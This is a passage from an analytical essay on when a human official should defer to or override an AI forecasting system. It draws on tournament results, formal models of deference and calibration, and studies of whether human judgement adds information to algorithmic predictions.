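The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a gap nearly as large as the previous year's. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI models with a standard prompt would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Those models are weaker than the specialised bots on the team.

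The Pros still have an edge as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. In spring, the bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

AI systems differ widely in accuracy. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten. In spring, none of Metaculus's own bots, which are commercial models given news and a standard prompt, finished in the top ten. An official who asks an ordinary chatbot about wheat cannot assume it is as accurate as the systems in the headlines.

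The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest with looser rules. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that one developer in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours. It adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Points also depend on how long a forecast stays close to the truth, which probably helps an AI system that can update its forecasts at any hour.

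Luck also plays a large part in a contest as small as the spring Cup, which had about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places. Partway through the summer Cup, only two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future compares the Cup results to exhibition matches. The FutureEval comparison is better evidence, and it shows a near tie.

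A system that nearly matches superforecasters is very likely to forecast better than most overseers on the kinds of questions these contests use. The Hindustan Times cites research from 2015 in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that would not as well at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did at 60. The official would be an exception if her own scored record were close to the superforecasters'.

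### Questions without much of a record

People who make decisions often need answers to other kinds of questions. The official, for example, wants to know whether a long-term purchase contract would make a ban less likely, which is both a conditional and a causal question.

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether AI systems that did well on ordinary questions also did well on conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, which spoke to the institute's researchers a year later, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand what they meant. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, and would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better answer.

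One idea for answering causal questions is to combine many conditional forecasts. An AI system could estimate the chance of a ban with and without a contract under every combination of other circumstances, such as a good or bad harvest and high or low bread prices. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. If the estimated chance of a ban were still lower with a contract when the other circumstances were the same, that would suggest that the contract was the cause. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method can fail if the list of circumstances omits something that affects both contracts and bans. It also relies on conditional forecasts, which the systems had trouble with before.

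AI forecasters have hardly any record on long-range questions because capable ones are so new. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup reach about four months ahead. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI company that competes in it, told the Hindustan Times that humans still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

Agreement between forecasters doesn't establish that they are accurate. Astral Codex Ten reports two AI systems' estimates of the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This suggests that the systems can reproduce a superforecaster's answer in minutes, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, since they may have relied on the same history of failed vaccines.

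### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have agreed with one another about AI progress and been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, to forecast risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

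Newer forecasts have also underestimated AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous math problems) that year. The blog counts this among the forecasters' failures. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, shortly before one did.

Some experts think these errors are not unusual. Events with a 5% probability sometimes happen, and the answers to questions about AI are closely correlated. A forecaster who misjudges the general speed of progress will get dozens of them wrong at once, so the long list of errors may reflect little more than one mistake. If so, future errors could go in either direction.

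Others suspect that the usual method of forecasting fails in this field. Good forecasters tend to start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the advice that "the world changes slowly most of the time". Following that advice will produce forecasts that are too low wherever change keeps speeding up, though it is sound for most governments and most wars. Where change is speeding up, people who reason from a broad theory, such as that models improve steadily as they get larger, may do better.

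If the second explanation is right, an overseer would have a reason to raise an AI system's forecasts of AI progress, but she wouldn't know by how much. Asking the system to assume that progress will be fast apparently doesn't help. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises its estimates on everything related to AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

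### From scored questions to unscored ones

An overseer who trusts a forecast because of the system's record assumes that the new question resembles the scored ones in the features that make forecasts fail. A shared subject may matter less. For the official, a good record on copper export bans may be better evidence about a wheat ban forecast than a good record on wheat prices, because both bans depend on what a few ministers decide in private.

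Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions with a useful historical base rate and 0.25 on questions without one, where it does no better than always saying 50%. If 90% of the scored questions have a useful base rate, its published score will be 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.115. If only 10% of the official's questions have one, she should expect a score of 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.235.

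She can make this correction if the record contains enough questions of each kind and she can tell the kinds apart. On ForecastBench, for example, about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. An official choosing between forecasts of 30% and 90% should look at how the system did on the other half. Reweighting can't show how accurate the system is on causal questions if the record contains none, and it doesn't help if the system behaves differently when it expects to be scored.

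The questions that get scored are also skewed towards events with plenty of public information, because someone has to be able to state each question precisely and find out the answer fairly soon.

However, the system can be less accurate on new questions than on old ones and still deserve deference, provided it remains more accurate than the overseer. Whatever makes a question hard for the system may make it hard for her too. The poor record on AI progress justifies less confidence in AI forecasts on that subject, but someone who prefers her own view needs evidence that she would have done better. Astral Codex Ten argues that some AI specialists did better than superforecasters, but the institute's 2022 tournament is a reason not to assume the same of experts in general.

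People may be tempted to decide that a question is unlike those AI forecasters have been scored on only after they see an answer they dislike. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI systems how likely a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down was, and they estimated 1% and 2.2%. His political allies are working for such a treaty. He concluded that the question was outside the range in which such systems are reliable, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views. He may be right about the treaty, but his judgment would be more convincing if he had made it before he asked.

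The official can sort her questions before she sees any forecasts. The question of whether the neighbour will ban wheat exports by 30 September is precise, close in time and widely reported, much like the questions on which the best systems are as accurate as superforecasters. The question of whether a contract would prevent the ban is not like those, so the system's record gives her much more reason to accept its 90% forecast of a ban than its 40% forecast of a ban if she offers the contract.

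## When is it rational to adopt a better forecaster's probability?

The AI system's record on precise, short-range questions gives the official good reason to take its 90% forecast of a wheat ban seriously, but she still has to decide what her own probability should be. Elga's rule was to copy an ideal forecaster's probability. That rule fails for forecasters who doubt themselves. Even when a forecaster has no self-doubt, someone can prefer the forecaster's judgement to her own and still have good reason to settle on a different probability.

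### Copying the expert

Philosophers call the copying rule Reflection. Let π be the official's own probabilities before she hears from the expert, and let P be the expert's probabilities, which she does not know yet. A vertical bar means "on the supposition that". Reflection requires

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

for every event q and every set of probabilities ρ that the expert might turn out to have. On learning that the expert gives an event a probability of x, she should give it x too.

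Suppose the ministry employs two analysts, Eva and Frank. One of them is the better forecaster, but nobody knows which, and the official wants to follow whoever it is. Eva thinks there is a 70% chance that she is the better one. If the official supposes that Eva is the better forecaster, Reflection requires the official to adopt all of Eva's opinions, including that 70%. But under that supposition, the probability that Eva is the better forecaster is 100%. The official cannot assign both probabilities, so she cannot follow Reflection while she thinks the expert might be someone who doubts their own expertise.

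In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call experts "modest" when they are unsure of their own expertise. They point out that the smartest and best-informed person in a room may well be unsure that she is, and that others can clearly still defer to her.

The most popular repair is New Reflection:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

The official should now adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning who the expert is. Eva would then be certain that she is the better forecaster, which removes the contradiction. Elga's answer to the cloud-seeding case uses the same idea.

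New Reflection is too permissive. Suppose Eva thinks it only 20% likely that she is the better forecaster, Frank thinks it only 20% likely that he is, and the official gives each of them 50%. The official then knows that the better forecaster, whoever it is, is further from the truth on this question than she is. Yet she satisfies New Reflection. If she supposes that Eva is the better forecaster, she becomes certain of it, and so would Eva on learning the same thing. The rule restricts only what the expert would think after learning that they are the better forecaster, so their actual opinions can be arbitrarily misleading.

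### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. An official defers to an expert if, for every decision, she would rather use the expert's probabilities than her own. Her own goals still determine which outcomes are good. She must choose whose probabilities to use before she hears the forecast.

To put this formally, let each option O have a payoff that depends on what happens. Let S be the policy of taking whichever option has the highest expected payoff according to the expert's probabilities. If Eπ is the payoff that the official expects, she defers when

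Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O)

for every option O in every decision she might face.

The two analysts who each give themselves a 20% chance of being the better forecaster fail this test. Suppose the official can bet on which of them is better, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she lets the better forecaster choose, she is certain to lose 1, because that analyst would bet on the other one. If she bets on Eva instead, her expected payoff is zero.

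If the official plans to adopt the better analyst's probabilities anyway, a bookmaker can make sure that she loses money. He first offers her a bet that wins 1.9 if Eva is the better analyst and loses 0.1 if Frank is. She gives each a 50% chance, so she expects to gain 0.9 and accepts. After she switches to the better analyst's probabilities, he offers a second bet that loses 2 if Eva is better and wins 2 if Frank is. If Eva is better, the official now thinks Frank probably is, so she accepts, loses 2 and ends up 0.1 down. If Frank is better, she now thinks Eva probably is, so she declines and stays 0.1 down from the first bet. Dorst and colleagues prove that such a pair of bets exists whenever a person plans to switch to probabilities that fail their test, and never when the probabilities pass.

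The test allows for reasonable self-doubt. Suppose that if Eva is the better forecaster, she is 90% sure that she is, and if Frank is, he is 80% sure that he is. Either way, the better forecaster's probability is closer to the truth than the official's 50%, so the official should let that person bet for her. She still cannot follow Reflection, because when she supposes that Eva is the better forecaster, she becomes certain of it, while Eva is only 90% sure.

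An expert can doubt herself only to a limited extent and still deserve deference. Her opinion must be a weighted average of what she would think on learning that she was the expert and what the other candidates think. Eva's 90% probability that she is the expert meets this condition, because it lies between the 100% she would then have and the 20% that Frank would give her. In the bad case, Eva gave herself 20% and Frank gave her 80%, which fails the condition because a weighted average of 100% and 80% cannot be below 80%.

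### Trust at every threshold

Nobody can go through every possible decision, so Dorst and colleagues looked for an equivalent condition on the probabilities themselves. They call it total trust. For any quantity X, let E(X) be the expert's estimate of it. Total trust requires

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, the official's own estimate should be at least t.

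On a single yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be a wheat ban, the official has to meet two kinds of condition. If she learns that the forecast is at least 80%, her probability should be at least 80%. If she learns that it is at most 20%, her probability should be at most 20%. The same applies to every other threshold.

Modest experts cause no contradiction here. An expert who learns that the expert's forecast is above the threshold may revise her own, but plausibly only upward. Her revised forecast would still be above the threshold, so the official can follow it.

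The condition has to cover all quantities, because trusting an expert's probabilities for individual events is not enough. Dorst and colleagues prove this with a numerical example, restated here in terms of wheat. The official gives a 17% chance that the neighbour will ban exports, 56% that it will set a quota and 27% that it will do nothing. A contract would gain her ministry 29 million after a ban, but lose it 3 million under a quota and 13 million if the neighbour does nothing, so by her own probabilities she expects to lose 0.26 million. The expert's probabilities depend on which outcome is coming, but in every case they would imply an expected gain, of 6.9 million, 0.3 million or 0.6 million. The official therefore knows in advance that the expert would sign the contract, but she would rather not. Yet her probabilities meet the threshold condition for every event, and even for every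 event conditional on another.

### Why trust means expecting better accuracy

Dorst and colleagues prove, for cases with finitely many possibilities, that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. The reasonable measures are the strictly proper scores, extended from probabilities to estimates of any quantity.

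The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a yes-or-no question, where every proper score is a weighted average of losses from decisions with different thresholds. Suppose the official thinks a ban has probability p, and take a decision whose threshold t is above p. Left to herself, she would not buy wheat. If she followed the expert, she would buy only when the forecast was at least t. Let c be her probability for a ban on learning that the forecast is that high. If a needless purchase costs t and an unprepared ban costs 1 − t, buying in those cases gives her an expected gain of

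c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t = c − t.

Under total trust, c is at least t, so she never expects to lose by following the expert. At thresholds below p, she would buy without the expert's forecast, and following the expert means not buying when that forecast is low. By the same reasoning, she doesn't expect to lose by not buying in those cases. She therefore expects the expert's forecasts to do at least as well as her own at every threshold, and hence on every weighted average of thresholds.

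The converse uses the same link between scores and decisions. If trust fails at some threshold, there is a proper score that puts nearly all its weight close to that threshold, and the official expects to be more accurate than the expert on that score.

A forecaster can have a better expected Brier score than you without warranting total trust. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, an expert gives an event a 90% probability half of the time, and it then happens in 80% of cases. The rest of the time she gives it 40%, and it never happens. Someone who always gives the event its overall frequency of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while the expert's is lower, at 0.165. But if an action is worth taking only when the event's probability is at least 85%, people who adopt the expert's forecasts will sometimes act when the chance is only 80%.

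Few real forecasters could pass at every threshold, so hardly anyone deserves total trust by this standard. But the official only needs the system to pass at the threshold for her own decision. If she should buy wheat whenever a ban is more than 50% likely, it doesn't matter to her that the system is a poor guide for people who need to be 85% sure.

### Trusting Alice and still correcting her

People usually defer to an expert only on certain subjects. *Deference Done Better* ends by discussing this kind of deference, and the essay *Local Trust* develops it with an example about rain. Alice is an excellent weather forecaster whose probability for rain is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Before you hear her forecast, you think rain is 40% likely. Your probability becomes 75% if you learn that her forecast is at least 75%, but 70% if you learn that it is exactly 75%.

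The following record over 120 days fits all of these numbers:

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| 0% | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%. But it rained on 27 of the 36 days when she said 75% or more (exactly 75%), and on 21 of the 84 days when she said 25% or less (exactly 25%). You therefore totally trust her about rain, and you would let her make any decision for you that depends only on whether it rains.

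Suppose you should cancel an outdoor event if rain is more than 72% likely, because you lose 0.72 if you cancel needlessly and 0.28 if the event is washed out. If you act on your own 40%, you never cancel, and you lose 13.44 over the 120 days. If Alice decides, you cancel on 36 days and lose 12.36. If you decide yourself but treat her 75% as 70%, you cancel only on the six days when she is certain of rain, and you lose 11.76.

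Accuracy follows the same order. Your constant 40% has a Brier score of 0.24, Alice's forecasts score 0.177 and her corrected forecasts score 0.175. You can rank another forecaster well above yourself and still improve on their number, although here the improvement is tiny compared with what you gain from using Alice's forecasts.

This can happen even if Alice has no self-doubt. Trusting her about everything, including bets on her own forecasts, would require you to copy her exactly. Suppose a bet on rain stands only if she says exactly 75%, and it wins 0.28 if it rains and loses 0.72 if it doesn't. Alice would take the bet because she expects to gain 0.03, but you expect to lose 0.02. If she only makes decisions whose payoffs depend only on whether it rains, nobody can single out her 75% forecasts in this way, and her excellent forecasts of 100% make up for them.

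Total trust is therefore a judgement about a policy, and it can allow her probability in a particular case to differ a lot from the forecast. Suppose the official totally trusts the AI system about export bans, and its forecast is exactly 90%. If a share s of its forecasts at or above 90% are exactly 90%, her probability can be as low as 1 − 0.1/s. If s is one half, the minimum is 80%. To stay at her original 30%, she would have to believe that no more than one in seven of these forecasts are exactly 90%, that most of those fail, and that the higher ones nearly always come true. Without evidence of such an odd pattern, she can't claim to trust the system and stay at 30%.

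### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

People disagree about whether an AI system's output should replace your own reasons or be weighed alongside them. This dispute grew out of one about human authorities, meaning people who are better placed than you to get a question right. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's view should replace your own reasons, a position known as preemption, while Jennifer Lackey argues that you should weigh it alongside them.

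The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the main argument for preemption, which is based on the authority's track record. Suppose someone makes up her own mind and then gives the authority's view extra weight. She makes mistakes as rarely as the authority does where she ends up agreeing with it, but at her own, higher rate where she still disagrees. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's accuracy only by letting its judgement replace hers completely.

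Suppose that, out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the official gets 70 right and the system gets 90 right, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of those. If she overrules it on a random half of the disagreements, she gets 80 right instead of the 90 she would get by always deferring. To beat the system, she would have to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, but if she can't tell which cases to pick, she would be right in about one in five.

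Lackey suggests deferring except when you are certain that the authority is wrong. Bokros, whose work Lange cites in support of weighing all your evidence, examined the dispute in terms of expected accuracy. Bokros replies that Lackey's policy requires you to be able to recognise the authority's mistakes reliably. If you can, you are better placed than the authority to judge those claims, so it does not count as an authority on them.

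This reply protects Raz's argument, but it means that authority has to be established claim by claim. The official has to know whether the system is better placed than she is to judge this claim about wheat, which a record averaged over many claims does not settle.

Raz's argument also fails for probabilities even if you can't spot individual mistakes. One premise of Bokros's version is that a person who does not defer completely will be less accurate than the authority. The rain example contradicts this. Alice is more accurate than you on every proper score, but you become more accurate than her by reading her 75% as 70%, even though you don't know on which of those days she is wrong.

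A defender of preemption could accept this. When you correct Alice's forecast, you use only what you know about Alice, not what you know about clouds or air pressure. Bokros separates adopting an authority's opinion from setting aside your own reasons, and here you set aside your own reasons without adopting Alice's opinion. Likewise, if the system's 90% forecasts had come true only 85% of the time, the official could ignore everything she knows about wheat and still arrive at 85%.

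Bokros's conclusion is closer to Lackey's view than the reply to her suggests, because Bokros accepts two exceptions to complete deference. One is for private cues, which Bokros treats as Elga does, but Bokros warns that an amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed may be unable to work out what the chief inspector would make of it, since it could mean something different to someone who has read the whole file. In that case, he may still do best to adopt her present opinion.

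The other exception arises because people are rarely certain that someone else is better placed to judge. If the official is 95% sure that the system is better placed than she is, and she has no evidence that the system lacks, Bokros would have her give her earlier opinion a weight of 5%. She would then put the chance of a ban at 87% instead of 90%. Her own opinion still counts, as Lackey says it should, but it would change her decision only if her threshold lay between 87% and 90%.

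### When the authority's advice is absurd

The best-known objection to preemption is that it seems to require blind trust. For example, a doctor who has always given you excellent advice might tell you to take 4,000 pills every hour. If her judgement replaces your own reasons, you seem to have no way to recognise that the advice would kill you.

Zagzebski and Elga both answer that you can be more certain that the advice is bad than that the doctor is a good guide. Bokros explains that this fits with deference because the rule is "if you judge her to be better placed, defer", and you can comply with it by no longer judging her to be better placed. Bokros tentatively suggests doing so when what the doctor tells you was less likely beforehand than your having misjudged her.

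That comparison should also account for how likely a failing authority would be to give this particular answer. Suppose a newspaper misprints one in a thousand winning lottery numbers, and it prints the winning number for a lottery with ten million tickets. The printed number was far less likely to win than the newspaper was to make a mistake, but you should still believe it, because a misprint would very rarely produce that particular number.

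In the doctor's case, the answer supports the objection. Suppose there was one chance in a million that 4,000 pills an hour was good advice, and one in a hundred that the doctor's judgement had failed. If a doctor whose judgement has failed gives advice this wild once in a thousand times, the advice is about ten times as likely to come from failed judgement as to be good.

The wheat forecast is much less suspicious, because the official already thought a ban was 30% likely. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the system had misread the question, perhaps by counting a quota as a ban. Suppose also that it gives a forecast of 90% or higher half the time when it misreads such questions, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Her probability that it misread this one then rises to about 12%. She has good reason to check how it interpreted the question, but not to discard the forecast.

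### AI systems as authorities

Drawing on Rico Hauswald's work, Lange argues that an AI system can be an authority even if it has no beliefs, because authority depends on being reliable and better placed than the user. He also cites Durán and Jongsma's argument that trust in an AI system depends on reliable outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. On this view, the official's inability to follow the system's reasoning doesn't rule out deference.

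Lange nevertheless thinks that preemption is riskier with AI than with people. A human expert asked about something beyond her expertise may hesitate, contradict herself or depart from the standards of her field, and a layperson can sometimes notice. Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. This is only partly true of forecasting systems, since a forecast of 60% does indicate uncertainty about the event. But it doesn't show whether the system has understood the question, and a system that has misunderstood it may still give a confident forecast of 90%.

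Lange also worries that people who stop using their own reasons will lose skill. A doctor who replaces her diagnosis with an AI system's, without knowing which features of the scan mattered, learns nothing she can use when the next case is unusual. Lange thinks that users who keep looking for reasons not to defer will keep more of their skill. Raz's argument leaves this out because it covers only the accuracy of present judgements. The official may lose nothing by copying the system's forecast this month, but after five years of copying she may no longer notice an absurd one. Lange's argument does not establish how quickly people lose such skills, which is an empirical question.

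Lange gives evidence that the system makes recurring errors as one reason to withhold or revisit deference. The rain example supports revisiting rather than withholding, because returning to your own 40% would be much less accurate than using Alice's forecasts, corrected or not.

Lange doubts that many current AI systems qualify as authorities. He requires sustained accuracy in the relevant domain, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to tell when they should not defer. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. There is a good case that the best forecasting systems have sustained accuracy on short-range public questions, and each question that resolves is a further check. It is harder for the official to tell when she should not defer, because the system usually forecasts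 better than she does in that field.

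## Can a less accurate person tell where a more accurate forecaster is wrong?

There is an argument that she cannot. If the official could recognise the AI system's bad forecasts, she could replace them with better ones. Her corrected forecasts would be more accurate than the system's, which would make her the better forecaster. Her record shows that she isn't, so she can't recognise the bad forecasts.

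Bokros makes a similar argument in reply to Lackey. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about software that decides whether a person or a model should answer each question. If the software needed a full account of how both behave, it could make the predictions itself and "disband the team".

The argument is flawed because the meaning of "the better forecaster" changes halfway through. The official's poor record comes from forecasts she made on her own, but she would make the corrected forecasts after seeing the system's number. Someone can be less accurate than the system when working alone and more accurate than it after seeing its forecast. Bridgewater's AI forecaster, for example, did slightly worse than market prices, but its forecasts still contained information that the prices lacked.

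To find errors, she needs information about particular cases that the forecast doesn't already contain. Her average accuracy doesn't reveal whether she has any.

### A thousand forecasts

Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI system has forecast 1,000 events, giving half of them an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance. For 50 events in each half, the overseer has a private cue suggesting that the event won't happen.

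| AI forecast | Private cue | Cases | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Present | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 80% | Absent | 450 | 390 | 86.7% |
| 20% | Present | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 20% | Absent | 450 | 95 | 21.1% |

If she knows only her cue, her best forecasts are 15% when it is present and 54% when it is absent. Her Brier score is then 0.236, hardly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. The system scores 0.160, and someone who knows both the system's forecast and the cue can score 0.139 by using the four frequencies in the table.

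The short argument holds for the 100 cases with the cue. Her 15% scores 0.128 on them and the system's forecasts score 0.310, so she is the better judge of those cases. On the other 900, she scores 0.248 and the system scores 0.143. The argument fails in general because it assumes that if she is less accurate on average over all 1,000 cases, she is less accurate on each one.

### When her evidence is screened off

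When a calibrated system gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A person can find errors in such a system's forecasts only if she can use her own evidence to pick out some group of events, all given the same chance by the system, that happen more or less often than forecast.

How much she gains depends on how far the forecast is from the event's actual frequency. If the event happens with frequency f in a group of cases, changing the forecast from q to f lowers the group's average Brier score by (q − f)². For the 80% forecasts with the cue, the reduction is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 per case. Those 50 cases are one in twenty of the total, but they account for almost nine-tenths of the improvement from 0.160 to 0.139.

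If the frequency equals q whatever her evidence is, the forecast screens off her evidence, meaning that once she knows the forecast, her evidence tells her nothing more about whether the event will happen. Suppose she has a different cue, present in 100 of the 80% cases and 400 of the 20% cases, and the event happens in 80 of those 100 cases and 80 of those 400. The event then happens in 32% of the cases with this cue and 68% of those without it. Using only this cue, she gets a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than she did with the old one, but she can no longer improve on the system. Events it puts at 80% happen 80% of the time with or without the cue, and events it puts at 20% likewise happen 20% of the time. Her cue only helps her guess which forecast the system gave. An official who follows the wheat trade through the same newspapers that the system reads may be in this position.

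If the system is miscalibrated, anyone with its record can correct its forecasts, so her evidence adds something only if the frequency given both q and h differs from the frequency given q alone. Nalisnick and colleagues use the same comparison to define calibration with respect to a grouping of cases. Forecasts are calibrated in this sense if learning a case's group leaves the frequency unchanged.

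Even if a person totally trusts a system, her own evidence may not be screened off, meaning that it may still add something once she knows the system's forecast. She could prefer the system's probabilities to her own across a whole list of questions and still know something about a few of them that the forecasts don't reflect.

### How selective she has to be

Having a useful cue is not enough, because she also has to override in the right cases and by a sensible amount. Suppose she changes the forecast from q to p in every case she flags, and the event happens in a share f of those cases. The change in the average Brier score on flagged cases is a saving of

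(q − f)² − (p − f)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2f).

When p is below q, this is positive only if f is below the midpoint between them. In general, an override helps if the true frequency is nearer to her number than to the system's.

Go back to the first cue, and suppose she changes 80% to 20% whenever she thinks the cue is present. This pays only if the event happens in fewer than half of the flagged cases. If a share s of her flags are real cue cases and the rest are ordinary 80% forecasts without the cue, the frequency among them is

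0.2s + 0.867(1 − s),

which is below 0.5 only when s is above 55%. So more than 55% of her flags in that group have to be real.

That is harder than it sounds, because only 50 of the 500 cases have the cue. Suppose she notices it in 80% of the cases where it is present, but also thinks she sees it in 10% of the cases where it is absent. She then flags 40 cases correctly and 45 wrongly, so only 47% of her flags are correct and her overrides make the forecasts worse. To break even in this example, she would have to be 11 times as likely to flag a case with the cue as one without it.

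Smaller overrides are safer. If 40% of her flags are real, the event happens in 60% of the flagged cases. Changing the forecast from 80% to 20% would then raise the Brier score by 0.12 per flagged case, while changing it to 60% would lower the score by 0.04. Whether her information helps depends on how far she moves the forecast.

The official's decision may require a larger share of her flags to be real than improving the Brier score does. Suppose the forecasts were about export bans and her threshold for buying wheat were a 25% chance of a ban. She should let her flags stop a purchase only if bans followed in fewer than 25% of the flagged cases, which requires at least 92.5% of the flags to be real.

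### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override, even though he was best known for showing that simple formulas often predict better than trained clinicians. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should override the formula.

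The broken leg meets the condition for an override almost perfectly. The formula doesn't include it because broken legs are too rare to show up in the data. An observer would rarely mistake an intact leg for a broken one, so nearly every flag is correct. The injury also brings the chance of a cinema trip close to zero, so even a drastic change to the forecast improves it.

Most private cues are weaker. Suppose the neighbour's trade minister tells the official by phone that he isn't planning a ban, and the system, which doesn't know about the call, says 90%. A minister who was planning a ban might well deny it, to prevent panic buying. Say that ministers give such denials in 90% of cases where no ban follows and 50% of cases where one does. If the denial is otherwise unrelated to the system's evidence, the odds of a ban fall from 9 to 1 to

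9 × 0.5/0.9 = 5 to 1,

or a probability of 83%. She should still buy the wheat. If ministers gave such denials before only 2% of bans, the probability would fall to 17% and she should not. Whether the call is a broken leg therefore depends on how ministers behave when they are about to close the border, and she may have few past cases to judge from.

Meehl's contemporary Gordon Allport objected to statistical prediction on broader grounds. He argued that if 80% of a group of delinquents reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent in the group has an 80% chance of reoffending. He is right if someone knows something relevant that sets the delinquent apart from the rest of the group. But everyone is different in some way, and most differences have nothing to do with the outcome. An overseer who rejects a forecast because "this case is different" has to name a difference that was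 associated with a higher or lower rate of the outcome in past cases.

### Groups that no test can find

Computer scientists have studied the same condition from the forecaster's side, asking what a forecaster must do so that nobody can find a group of cases where its forecasts are off.

A forecast can be calibrated for a group and still be wrong about some of its members. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender whose algorithm gives every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that number is the community's average repayment rate, the algorithm is calibrated for the community, but its forecast is too low for every member who is a good risk. They propose a stronger standard called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in some large collection,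 such as all the groups that a short decision tree can pick out from the lender's data. The groups may overlap.

The method is to find a group where the forecasts are off, shift them by the size of the error, and repeat. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process has to end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this method can repair any existing forecaster without making it less accurate.

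The groups have to be identifiable in advance. Suppose an auditor waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of borrowers who repaid more often than the algorithm predicted. The algorithm may have been wrong about them, or they may have been lucky. It is reasonable to attribute the difference to an error in the algorithm only if someone could have picked out the group from the data beforehand.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) restates the idea as a test. A tester receives a case with either its real outcome or a simulated one, drawn at random using the forecast as the probability. The forecasts pass if no test in a given class accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than simulated ones. In the thousand-case example, one possible test accepts a case when the forecast was 80%, the cue is present, and the event did not happen. It accepts 40 of the 1,000 real cases (4%) but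 would accept only about 10 simulated ones (1%). The forecasts therefore fail if the class includes tests that can use the cue.

Multicalibration covers only groups identifiable from the system's own data, and a private cue, such as a phone call to the official overseeing the system, isn't in that data. A developer could truthfully report that the system is calibrated for forecasts about wheat, bans, small countries and every combination of these, but its 80% forecasts could still come true only 20% of the time in cases where the official has had such a call.

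### Testing whether a person adds anything

Given enough resolved cases, one can test whether a person's judgement adds information. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) sort cases into groups within which no model in a chosen class can usefully predict the outcome, then check whether the person's predictions still correlate with the outcome inside each group. If they do, a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement will beat every model in the class in that group. It lowers the squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between the person's judgement and the outcome, minus a small allowance for whatever the models can still predict.

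The thousand-case example shows where the factor of four comes from. Among the 80% forecasts, the person's judgement counts as 0 when the cue is present and 1 when it is absent. Its covariance with the outcome is 0.78 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.06, and its variance is 0.09. The exact saving is the squared covariance divided by the variance, 0.0036/0.09 = 0.04. A quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above one quarter, so the saving is always at least four times the squared covariance, or 0.0144 in this example.

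Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays to compare how well three radiologists and eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in the 148 cases where all eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis, the radiologists could partly tell which patients were sick and which were healthy. One of them correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in this group while still identifying 84% of the sick ones.

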